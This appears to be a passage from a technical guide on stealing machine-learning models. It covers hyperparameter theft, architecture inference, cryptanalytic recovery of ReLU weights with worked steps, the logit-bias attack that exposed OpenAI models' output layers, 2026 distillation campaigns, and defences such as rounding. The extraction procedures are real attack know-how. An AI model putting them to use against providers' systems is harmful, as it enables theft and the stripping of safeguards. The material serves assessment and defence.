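The third method cost 84% less than the first. Its price included two cents for the 200 queries the researchers used to steal the weights. The error is relative to the full model's accuracy. If the full model were right 90% of the time, an error of 0.92% would be a difference of about 0.8 percentage points, and an error of 5.1% would be a difference of about 4.6 percentage points.

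The method works because accuracy usually changes little when λ is slightly off. Using a small sample therefore lowers accuracy only a little if the sample affects only λ, and more if it also determines the weights. In simulations, the savings grew with the size of the dataset. For another type of classifier, tuning on a 1% sample of the bank data and then retraining was about 15 times faster than tuning on all the data, with almost no loss of accuracy.

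The Amazon trial is better evidence that the attack saves money than that it can steal a platform's secret. SigOpt, a separate tuning service, chose λ, so the trial only simulated a platform that hides its own choice. The sample also had only about 680 records, and a customer skilled enough to run the attack could cross-validate that many on a laptop for free. Wang and Gong reply that even 1% of a very large dataset may be too much to process locally, and that someone could sell the attack as a service to customers without the skill. The saving then depends on the platform having a better tuning method, or much more computing power, than the customer.

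### Rounding the weights

Errors in the weights carry over to λ̂, so a service could round the weights before releasing them. Rounding to one decimal changed the models' performance on new data by less than 2%. It made every estimate of λ worse, by an amount that depended on the penalty. On a diabetes dataset, the error grew by a factor of 10¹¹ for ridge regression, which has a squared (L2) penalty, and by a factor of 100 for LASSO, which has an absolute (L1) penalty.

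The equations explain the direction of this result. With an L2 penalty, each equation gives λ as the slope of the loss divided by twice the weight, with the sign reversed. With an L1 penalty, the divisor is 1 or −1. Rounding introduces an error in the slope. For a weight of 0.1, the L2 equation divides that error by 0.2, making it five times as large, while the L1 equation leaves its size unchanged. Trained weights are often small, so the L2 penalty usually gives more protection, although the L1 penalty can give more for weights above about 0.5.

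The factor of 10¹¹ exaggerates the difference. Wang and Gong call an algorithm better defended if its error grows more, which favours ridge regression because its error was almost zero before rounding. The error that remains after rounding is more useful to an assessor. For LASSO, that error was still about 0.1% or less, so rounding to one decimal gave little protection.

The effect of rounding also depends on the loss. On one dataset, rounding increased the error by a factor of 100 for the hinge loss, which support vector machines often use, compared with 100,000 for logistic regression. The hinge loss is zero for examples that the model classifies correctly by a wide enough margin and rises in a straight line for the rest. A small change to the weights moves few examples across the margin, so the slope of the loss barely changes, which probably explains the smaller increase in error.

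A customer who only wants a good model doesn't need the exact λ. With weights rounded to one decimal and a 10% sample of the bank data, stealing λ and retraining was still six times faster than full tuning, and the relative accuracy error was about 0.1%.

### Deep networks that never reach a minimum

The only neural networks in these tests had three layers, counting the input and output. The survey *Inference Attacks* (2024) accordingly describes the method as limited to simple algorithms and simple networks. There is good reason to doubt that the method would work unchanged on deep networks.

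One is that training may never bring the slopes close to zero. Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, measured the overall size of the gradient during training. It fell, as theory predicts, for a small image classifier and for the language model BERT with a suitable training method. It hardly fell for the language model GPT-2, and it rose for a classifier trained on the large ImageNet dataset, although both models kept improving. These results are a warning but not a direct test of the attack, which needs the slopes of the loss and the penalty to cancel out. If the measured gradient covered only the loss, it would not be zero even at a perfect minimum of the loss plus the penalty.

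Normalisation causes a different problem. Many deep networks rescale the numbers that a layer produces, so doubling all the weights in that layer leaves the network's answers unchanged. The loss is therefore flat along the direction of the weights, but the penalty always falls as the weights shrink. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) shows that networks of this kind can have only trivial points where all the slopes of the loss plus the penalty are zero. With an L2 penalty, the flat loss also makes the numerator of the attack's formula zero, so the attack would return λ̂ = 0 whatever the true setting was. An attacker might do better with the output layer, which usually has no normalisation after it and which Wang and Gong used in their networks.

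The equation also leaves out many important settings, such as the number of layers, the size of each training step and the number of examples per step. These settings don't multiply a penalty, so setting the gradient to zero doesn't reveal them, and recovering them takes other methods.

### Predicting a network's design from its answers

*Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017) describes a three-step attack that uses a classifier trained on the answers of other classifiers. Given a network's answers to a fixed set of queries, this classifier predicts the network's design and training settings.

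1. Train thousands of networks with known settings. The researchers trained 10,000 classifiers of handwritten digits, varying such things as the number of layers, the training algorithm and the share of the data used. They discarded those with less than 98% accuracy and combined some of the rest into ensembles.
2. Send the same 100 images to 5,000 of these networks, and train the second classifier to predict 12 settings from the answers.
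3. Send the 100 images to the target model and read off the predictions.

The researchers tested this on 1,000 other networks from the same collection. They also tried designing the query images to reveal as much as possible.

| What the target model returns | Queries | Average accuracy over 12 settings |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so the attacker guesses | 0 | 34.9% |
| The most likely digit | 100 ordinary images | 39.5% |
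| The least likely digit | 100 ordinary images | 54.4% |
| All ten digits in order of likelihood | 100 ordinary images | 69.7% |
| Confidence values for all ten digits | 100 ordinary images | 73.4% |
| Scores for all ten digits | 100 designed images | 80.1% |
| The most likely digit | 1 designed image per setting | 52.7% |

Accuracy varied widely between settings. Using confidence values on ordinary images, the attack was right 94.6% of the time about whether a network was trained with dropout, a method that randomly switches off units during training. Guessing would be right half the time. The attack identified the training algorithm 71.8% of the time and the number of examples per training step 50.4% of the time, against 33.3% by chance for each. In 90% of cases, it also identified which of seven portions of the data a network had learned from.

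Returning only the most likely digit seems to stop the attack only if the attacker sends ordinary images, because good classifiers nearly always agree on those. In the last row, one designed image made networks with a max-pooling layer (which shrinks an image by keeping the largest number in each patch) tend to answer "1" and the others "0". The answer correctly showed whether a network had that layer 94.8% of the time. A service could notice such images, since they don't look like normal digits.

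The target models were also unusually convenient because they came from the same collection as the attacker's own networks. When the attacker's networks had two or three layers of each type and the targets had four, the version with designed queries kept 81% of its advantage over guessing. That figure excludes predictions of the number of layers, because a classifier trained without four-layer networks cannot output "four". *DREAM* (2023) points out that the attacker also had the advantage of networks trained on the target model's own training data. It removes this requirement by training the second classifier on networks trained on several kinds of data. A later version, *DREAM* (2024), covers more settings and adds vision transformers, a newer type of image network.

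Oh and colleagues also tried to identify the family of larger image classifiers, using 19 public networks from five families. With 100 queries they were right 90.4% of the time, against 20% by chance. They then used the predicted family to design images that would fool the target model. This raised the success rate only slightly, from 82.2% to 85.7%, while full access to the target gave 100%.

### Estimating the size of a language model

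Nobody can train thousands of large language models to run the same attack on them, but an attacker can compare a hidden model with public ones. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, estimate a model's depth from the time it takes to start answering. They send long prompts and ask for very short answers, so that nearly all the time goes into reading the prompt. The time is then roughly

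$$T \approx \beta L \ell^2 d + \alpha$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $\ell$ the length of the prompt and $d$ the model's width, meaning how many numbers represent each token inside it. The attacker finds the constants β and α by timing public models, and gets the width from a separate attack.

Suppose that, after subtracting α, a public model with 32 layers takes 2 seconds to read a prompt and a hidden model of the same width takes 3. The hidden model should then have 48 layers. If the attacker overestimates its width by 20%, the estimate drops to 40. The parameter count follows from the depth and width. In a model built like Llama 3, each layer has about 13d² parameters, so 48 layers with a width of 4,096 have about 10.5 billion, and the vocabulary adds about a billion.

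For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the average error was about 50% for both depth and parameter count, even when the true width was known. With an error of that size, the estimate for a model with 8 billion parameters could be anywhere from 4 to 12 billion. For smaller models, the error often exceeded 100%. Ellis and colleagues report an average depth error of only 25% using estimated widths, but apparently for a different selection of models, so the method's precision is uncertain. The timing measurements take about 10 million tokens, while estimating the width takes more than 200 billion. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, the timing would cost $10 and the width estimate more than $200,000. The method assumes that the attacker's constants suit the target's hardware and software, and the researchers had not tested it across varied services.

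Other methods estimate a model's size from how much it has memorised. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tests for obscure facts that a model can't work out by reasoning, on the principle that storing more facts takes more parameters. Ordinary benchmarks are unsuitable because newer small models match older large ones on reasoning. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) measures how well a model completes well-known texts. This gives a lower bound on size, because a large model may have memorised less than it could have.

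If the hidden model is a public one under another name, the attacker can identify it and look up its design. *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies models from their one-word answers to everyday questions. With forty answers, the method picks the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases. It can't reveal the design of a model that isn't on the list.

Such tests can seem more accurate than they are. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) describes a method for recognising related models from how they count the tokens in a prompt. The method worked perfectly on the models used to develop it. On new models, it could be applied to only half the pairs, and it detected only half of the related pairs among those. An assessor should therefore test any such method on models that were not used to choose its questions or thresholds.

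### Signals from the hardware

A computer's running time, memory use, power consumption and electromagnetic emissions depend on the calculations it performs. According to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025), such signals can reveal the number and types of layers in a network. An attacker usually needs access to the hardware or to software running beside the model. The staff classifier is therefore at greater risk if it runs inside the door camera, where a visitor could reach it, than if it runs in a guarded data centre.

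A model's weights are much harder to recover from physical signals than its design. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues note in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) that earlier researchers had recovered whole architectures this way but only small numbers of weights. In their simulations, an attacker with perfect measurements could build working approximations of some networks, but the number of measurements needed grew exponentially with the network's depth. The attack failed when the measurements had realistic noise. Recovering all of a model's exact weights under realistic conditions remained an open problem in November 2026.

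The training software can also leak the settings. In *(A)iSpy* (2026), compromised software hides them in the model's weights, where an accomplice can read them once the owner publishes the model. Restricting queries or shielding the hardware would not prevent this, so an owner who wants to keep the settings secret also has to check the training software.

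## Copying deep networks and language models

The largest network that Tramèr and colleagues copied had 2,225 parameters. Attackers have since imitated image classifiers with millions of parameters, and US companies accuse Chinese competitors of using answers from US models to train their own language models. Such copies can be useful without being exact, so before testing, an assessor has to decide what kind of copy would harm the owner.

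### Three ways to score a copy

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) classifies attacks by what the attacker wants from the copy.

| Goal | Score | Inputs that count | Who wants it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal skill at the task | Share of the copy's answers that are correct | Ordinary cases | A competitor, or a customer who wants free predictions |
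| Fidelity | Share of the copy's answers that match the target's, right or wrong | Ordinary cases, or inputs altered to cause errors | Someone who wants to practise other attacks on the copy |
| Exact weights | Largest difference between the two models' outputs | Every possible input | Someone who wants to study the target's inner workings |

Suppose the staff classifier gets 111 of its 120 test photographs right. One copy makes six mistakes, all on photographs that the target gets right. Its accuracy is 95%, higher than the target's 92.5%, but it disagrees with the target on 15 photographs, so its fidelity is only 87.5%. A second copy repeats the target's nine mistakes and adds three of its own. Its accuracy is only 90%, but its fidelity is 97.5%. Someone looking for a disguise that fools the door camera would prefer the second copy, because a disguise that works on it is more likely to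 work on the target.

Showing that a copy is exact is much harder. Jagielski and colleagues describe networks with 3k hidden units that return zero for all but a tiny fraction of inputs. To copy one exactly, an attacker has to find that fraction, which takes on the order of 256^k queries for images with 256 brightness levels. That is about 17 million queries with nine hidden units and about 10²⁴ with 30. These networks are contrived, but they show why many matching answers can't prove that a copy is exact. Even someone with both sets of weights may be unable to check, because determining whether two networks agree on all inputs is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it efficiently in every case.

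### Copying a skill with unrelated pictures

In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) copied image classifiers without knowing their design, their training data or what their labels meant. The attacker sends the target a collection of images, records the confidence values it returns, and trains a network of any suitable design to give the same values for the same images.

The images can be unrelated to what the target was trained to recognise. A bird classifier given a photograph of an empty beach still divides its confidence among the species, perhaps 0.6 for a tern, 0.3 for a grebe and almost nothing for a finch. The answer is wrong, but it reveals that the target associates water and open sky with terns. Training on thousands of such answers teaches the copy a good deal about birds.

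Orekondy and colleagues found that querying the target with random images from a different source than its training data produced a copy that performed well, even when the copy's design differed from the target's. Choosing the queries by reinforcement learning, which favours the kinds of image that have proved useful so far, improved the results in some settings. Their targets included classifiers of birds, indoor scenes and eye disease. They also made what they call a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service for $30. When they tried the 2016 approach of Tramèr and colleagues on their targets, the copies did no better than chance.

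Some of a copy's skill may come from pre-training rather than from the target's answers. *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), a survey, describes later tests in which copies with a different design from the target did well, provided that both copy and target had started from pre-trained networks. Such networks can already pick out edges, textures and shapes, so the no-query baseline should start from the same pre-trained network as the copy.

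An attacker with no suitable photographs can query the target with artificial images. One approach starts with a few of the target's training images and repeatedly makes tiny changes to them. According to *D-ADD* (2025), this produces much less accurate copies of the target than other attacks do, because it aims to map the target's boundaries for use in other kinds of attack. An attack called DFME needs no starting images. It uses a generator to produce them, and the attacker trains the copy to match the target on these images while training the generator to find images on which the copy and target still disagree.

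Training the generator requires the slopes of the target's outputs, which a black-box attacker has to estimate through extra queries. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports that such attacks need millions of queries, compared with thousands for Knockoff Nets. DFME's copies reached 99% of the target's accuracy on photographs of house numbers with 2 million queries, and 92% on a set of small colour photographs with 20 million. At 50 cents per 1,000 queries, that would cost $1,000 and $10,000. Both tasks had only ten classes, so the results are weak evidence of what it would cost to copy a classifier with thousands. For most attackers, collecting ordinary photographs is cheaper than training a generator.

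### Why retraining falls short on fidelity

Jagielski and colleagues improved this kind of attack so that it needed a sixteenth as many queries as earlier methods. Part of the saving comes from the fact that a photograph should keep its label after a small shift or crop, so the copy can also learn from images the attacker never sent to the target. They tested the attack on a leading classifier trained on a billion private labelled images, while the attacker had only part of a public collection of 1.3 million.

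These methods can produce a skilled copy, but they have trouble reproducing the target's mistakes. Suppose a classifier with one input is trained on one example of Boris at 0 and one of Anna at 1. Any threshold between them fits both examples. Training might put it at 0.4 in one run and 0.6 in another, and the two classifiers would then disagree on every input in between. A thief can find the target's threshold in a few queries when there is only one input, but when the input is a photograph of 10,304 pixels, the space between the training photographs is far too large to search completely.

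The outcome of training depends on the random starting weights, the order of the examples and even tiny differences in how a graphics processor adds numbers. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) points out that this randomness affects both the original model and the copy. Jagielski and colleagues also cite a proof that, for a broad class of learning methods that includes ordinary gradient training, the number of examples needed to imitate a deep network with random weights grows exponentially with the network's depth. Trained networks do not have random weights, so the proof suggests that copying them could be hard but does not establish it.

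The owner can measure the effect of randomness by training the same model twice with different random starts. An assessor needs this comparison to judge whether a copy's fidelity is high. If the two versions agree on 94% of new photographs, a thief whose copy reaches 94% fidelity has done about as well as the owner could by training again. A copy that reaches 99% must have picked up details of this particular model.

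### Reading weights from the kinks

An attacker can avoid this randomness by working out the weights directly. The method relies on the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which many networks use in their hidden layers. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. As an input changes, the network's output follows a straight line that bends when a unit switches on or off.

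In Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, these bends play the part of clues to a cipher's secret key. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = 3\max(0,\;2x_1 - x_2 - 1) + \max(0,\;x_1 + x_2 + 1)$$

The attacker sees only the output and wants the first unit's weights.

1. Keep $x_2$ at 0 and raise $x_1$ from 0 to 1. The output is 1 at the start and 5 at the end. On a straight line it would be 3 in the middle, but it is 1.5, so there is a kink somewhere.
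2. Test each half in the same way. The output at 0.25 is 1.25, exactly between 1 and 1.5, and the output at 0.75 is 3.25, exactly between 1.5 and 5. Both halves are straight, so the kink is at 0.5. Most kinks take many more halvings to find.
3. Measure the slope for each input on both sides of the kink. To the left, the slopes are 1 and 1. To the right, they are 7 and −2.
4. Subtract. The differences are 6 and −3. The other unit is switched on at both sides and adds the same slopes to each, so it cancels out.
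5. Find the constant. The unit's total is zero at the kink, so 6 × 0.5 − 3 × 0 + b = 0 and b = −3.

The original unit has hidden weights of 2 and −1, a constant of −1 and an output weight of 3. The attacker's copy has hidden weights and a constant that are three times the original values, and an output weight of 1. The two units give the same answers, so the attacker could not tell them apart with any query.

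The sign is harder to find because the attacker doesn't know on which side of the kink the unit is switched on. A unit with weights of −6 and 3 and a constant of 3 would bend the output at the same place by the same amount, and the difference between the two versions is a straight line. In a deep network, the attacker needs the right signs in one layer before moving on to the next, because each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Trying every combination of signs for a layer of 256 units would take 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

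Some weights in deeper layers are also harder to recover. If a unit in an earlier layer is switched off near the kink, its output there is zero, so the attacker learns nothing about the weight that connects it to the next layer. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes how to recover these weights by finding several kinks caused by the same unit under different conditions and combining the information from them.

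### The largest networks recovered so far

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov recovered a network that classified handwritten digits. It had about 100,000 parameters but only one hidden layer. The attack took less than an hour and about 3 million queries, which would have cost about $1,500 at 50 cents per 1,000 queries. For every input, the copy's output was within 0.00000003 of the original's.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez et al., 2024) solved the problem of the signs. On a network with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million parameters, its method replaced the search through 2²⁵⁶ combinations with a calculation that took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer. That time covers only the signs. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* found that recovering the weights up to sign was the slower part. Its improved attack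 took 98 minutes to recover a digit classifier with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters. Neither paper's tests copied a network of 1.2 million parameters in full.

Other researchers recover weights from labels alone. The attacker can't measure slopes, but the boundary between two labels also bends where a unit switches on or off. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) challenges an earlier claim that the work grows only moderately with network size, and argues that the number of queries can rise exponentially with depth. It proposes recovering some of the missing weights from the next layer.

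*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) builds on this and recovers classifiers of digits and clothing with four and six hidden layers, each 16 units wide. Every copy agreed with its target on more than 98% of 100,000 random noise inputs, though agreement on real pictures could be different. The attack misses units that are never or almost never on. Omitting a unit that is never on does no harm, but one that is on very rarely could produce behaviour that a test on random inputs would not find.

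A language model with 8 billion parameters is 80,000 times the size of the largest network that Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov recovered. The attacks need very precise outputs, because the attacker compares answers to almost identical inputs. In the example, raising $x_1$ by 0.001 just past the kink changes the output by 0.007, and rounding to two decimals could hide the change. Qaiss and colleagues note that the attacks typically need 64-bit numbers and simple networks whose layers don't get wider. The attacks therefore don't work on the larger image networks with 16-bit numbers that the team studied. Researchers are removing some of these limits. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) covers convolutional networks, and Asselineau and colleagues presented work on units other than ReLU at a cryptography conference in August 2026.

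### Finding a language model's width

Language models raise further difficulties because they accept tokens, which an attacker can't change by a tiny amount such as 0.001, and because they contain components that these attacks can't handle. The attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) starts with the output layer instead.

A language model summarizes the text so far in a list of internal numbers before it picks the next token. The length of this list is the model's width. The output layer has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary and uses that row to compute the token's score from the list. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. For example, one version of LLaMA has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096.

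Take a vocabulary of four tokens and a width of two. For three different prompts, the internal numbers are (2, 1), (1, 3) and (4, −3), which gives these scores:

| Token | Hidden weights | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 0, 1 | 1 | 3 | −3 |
| C | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 1, −1 | 1 | −2 | 7 |

The attacker sees only the last three columns. In every row, the score for prompt 3 is three times the score for prompt 1 minus twice the score for prompt 2. Any further prompt would also give a combination of the columns for prompts 1 and 2, because the model computes all four scores from two numbers. The smallest number of columns from which all the others can be built is called the rank, and here it is 2, the same as the width.

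For a real model, the attacker collects scores for more prompts than the largest plausible width and computes the rank. Rounding errors prevent any column from being an exact combination of the others, so the attacker uses the singular value decomposition, which measures how much each additional direction contributes. The contributions drop sharply once the width is reached. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, slightly more than 2,048 prompts were enough. Carlini and colleagues tested six open models, and their estimates were within one of the true width for five. For the sixth, the smallest version of GPT-2, they estimated 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

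The same scores reveal most of the output layer. In the columns for prompts 1 and 2, row C is the sum of rows A and B, just as it is in the hidden weights. The attacker has the right relationships between tokens but not the original coordinates. In the example, converting the recovered coordinates to the original ones requires an unknown 2 × 2 table of numbers. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains how to narrow down the possibilities. A language model usually rescales its internal numbers so that they lie on a sphere. The scores therefore lie on a stretched sphere, and fitting its shape leaves only a rotation or reflection unknown. Carlini and colleagues prove that queries alone can't completely recover the original coordinates in a standard language model.

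### What the attack cost and how the providers responded

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned the scores for every token. OpenAI's service returned log probabilities for only the top five tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. If an attacker adds the same large bias to five tokens, all five rise to the top, and the differences between their log probabilities equal the differences between their original scores. With one token kept as a reference, each query gives the relative scores of the other four. To find the width, the attacker needs scores for only slightly more tokens than the width, not for the whole vocabulary. For a width of 2,048, this takes about 512 queries for each of 2,048 prompts, or roughly a million in all.

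The attack recovered the whole output layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, and confirmed that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048, respectively. It also found the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $200. Carlini and colleagues estimated that recovering that model's whole output layer would have cost less than $2,000 in queries. They obtained OpenAI's approval before taking any weights and deleted the data afterwards.

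They also warned every provider they knew to be vulnerable, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive. Finding the width was far more expensive with the more restrictive interface that Ellis and colleagues assumed in 2026.

The output layer is a small part of the model and can't answer questions on its own, though its width helps an outsider estimate the model's size. The larger lesson for an assessor is that combining two harmless-looking options, a short list of log probabilities and an adjustable bias, exposed parameters more cheaply than either option would have alone.

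### The distillation campaigns of 2026

A competitor who wants a language model's skills can train on its answers without having its weights. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three laboratories of doing this and reported 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, divided very unevenly among the three.

| Laboratory | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Main skills targeted |
|---|---|---|
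| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and using software tools |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, using tools and computers, vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, acceptable replies on censored topics |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the total. Anthropic reports that it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. It also reports that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic later accused Alibaba too, alleging 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts in six weeks.

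The number of exchanges is a poor guide to their value. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes a university project in Shanghai that selected only about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model. The researchers translated them to make 10,750 training examples and used these to train a 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen.

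The NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations in their September advisory. They allege that six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) have extracted billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy, and call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data.

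The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after DeepSeek had first released R1 that January. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but that wouldn't explain why GPT-5 falls outside the stated dates. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason not to treat every item on the lists as an established case of copying without permission.

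On 30 September, OpenAI reported a smaller campaign aimed at its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines adversarial distillation as the systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help train or improve another. Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when it stopped the activity. OpenAI attributed a core cluster to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but it published no evidence for this and said it was unclear whether all the activity was connected. The published figures show an attempt to collect data, but not that anyone trained a model on it.

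### Standard practice, broken terms or theft

Distillation itself is legal and common. Anthropic and the three agencies call it a legitimate technique, but they object to who used it, on whose models and with what permission. Fudan University (2026), in a Chinese commentary on the dispute, describes it as a widely accepted industry technique that US companies have recast as theft and a threat to national security. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent US developers have also built products on Chinese open models. This differs from the disputed distillation because the Chinese developers had chosen to publish those models.

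OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's prohibit it without permission. Breaking such terms is a breach of contract, and using fraudulent accounts may make the offence worse, but neither these violations nor the technical term "model stealing" determines whether the answers were legally property that someone could steal. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne, US officials told Chinese regulators that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice and said they were open to acting against actual theft, but made no specific commitments.

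The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese progress. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic says the progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It uses this claim to argue for restrictions on chip exports, which it has long supported, so it has an interest in the answer.

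None of these sources reports training the same model with and without the distilled data and comparing the results, which would settle the matter. The number of exchanges is no substitute for that comparison, because sixteen million exchanges might supply a model's most important skill or merely duplicate what its developers could have obtained elsewhere.

### What a distilled model inherits

A distilled model learns mainly from the questions its developer asked. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes copying one skill, such as mathematics or coding, from copying a model's general ability to follow instructions. Copying general ability usually takes far more data, because the questions have to cover many subjects. More data also brings diminishing returns. In the standard theory the paper uses, the gap between a distilled model's performance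 on its training examples and on new ones shrinks with the square root of the number of independent examples, so halving the gap takes four times as many. A competitor with a limited budget therefore does best to focus on one valuable skill, and Anthropic's account fits that pattern.

A narrow skill can take few queries to copy. *JUDGESTEALER* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that copies a model's skill at judging other models' answers, which companies use to test and train their own systems. The attacker asks the target to score single answers, then derives comparisons and rankings from the scores. Scoring five answers to one question takes five queries and also gives ten comparisons. Sun and colleagues treat about 2,000 queries as a normal number for such an attack. In tests on several targets, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the copies' best accuracies were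 87.0% at comparing two answers, 73.3% at scoring one and 71.6% at ranking a list. Picking one of two answers at random would be right about half the time.

The student doesn't receive the target's weights, and it doesn't automatically gain skills its developer never asked the target about. According to the Reuters report, distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. The Shanghai researchers who trained Qwen on OpenAI's answers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

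Anthropic argues that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's protections against uses such as developing biological weapons, but it reports no test of this in its post. The argument is strongest for protections outside the model, such as a separate filter on dangerous requests, because a student model trained on the original's answers gets no copy of the filter. A student could learn to refuse such requests from examples of the original's refusals, but a developer who asks only about coding will collect few of these and can delete them. An assessor would have to test whether the finished student refuses dangerous requests, because a high score on the copied skill doesn't show this.

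The student is also a poor substitute for the target in attacks on training data. Jagielski and colleagues note that membership inference benefits from a copy that closely reproduces the target's confidence values, but training on text alone doesn't ensure that. A membership inference test on the student would mostly detect the questions and answers its developer had collected. Private details could still reach the student if the target had repeated them in its answers, so an owner worried about such leaks has to test the target.

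## Defending a model against copying

A copy can be trained on the same answers that make a model useful to customers, so defences mostly make copying slower, more expensive or easier to prove. A service can return less information, interfere with copying while it is under way, or look for traces of its own answers in a finished model. All of these defences have some downside for honest users, which an assessor should measure along with the protection.

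### Returning less

The simplest defence is to round the confidence values. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues repeated their equation-solving attack on softmax models with rounded values. Rounding to four or five decimals changed nothing. Rounding to two decimals made the copies worse, but they were still far better than copies made from labels alone.

The earlier two-feature logistic regression shows why. Its hidden weights are 2 and −1, and its offset is 0.5. The table shows what the same three queries recover when the service rounds its answers. The last column gives the value of the second feature at which the label changes when the first is 1.

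| Decimals | Answers returned | First weight | Second weight | Offset | Label changes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 0.6225, 0.9241, 0.3775 | 2.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Two | 0.62, 0.92, 0.38 | 1.95 | −0.98 | 0.49 | 2.49 |
| One | 0.6, 0.9, 0.4 | 1.79 | −0.81 | 0.41 | 2.71 |

With two decimals, all three recovered numbers are about 2% too small. Because they shrink by about the same proportion, the boundary hardly moves, and the copy gives the same label as the original for nearly every input. With one decimal, the weights shrink by different proportions and the boundary shifts.

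Rounding confidence scores hinders the attacker more when the scores are near 0 or 1. A confidence of 0.998 becomes 1.00, and ln(1.00/0) is undefined, so that query gives the attacker no equation. Rounding may also protect decision trees better than linear models, since it can make two leaves indistinguishable in the path-finding attack.

Few customers would miss the third decimal of a confidence value, but removing the values altogether makes the model less useful to them. A fraud team that can check only 100 payments a day, for example, needs the values to pick the riskiest of those labelled "suspicious". In the 2016 tests, removing the values made softmax models 100 times as expensive to copy, but copying even the largest still cost less than $7.

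A language model's reasoning, the working it writes before its answer, is often the most valuable thing to withhold. OpenAI calls this "protected reasoning" and warns that it can help others reproduce a model's capabilities. In *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on Anthropic's tests, 许 reports that a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. A student trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. The report doesn't include the student's score before this training. If that score was 70%, training on the summaries added almost nothing, but if it was 40%, the summaries produced most of the gain that the full reasoning did.

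Hiding a model's reasoning makes it harder for customers to supervise the model when it works on its own. O'Shei (2026) objects in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that customers pay for the reasoning tokens, and that the reasoning is often the first sign of a task going wrong. Without it, customers may not notice the problem until the model has done something destructive.

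### Why differential privacy doesn't prevent copying

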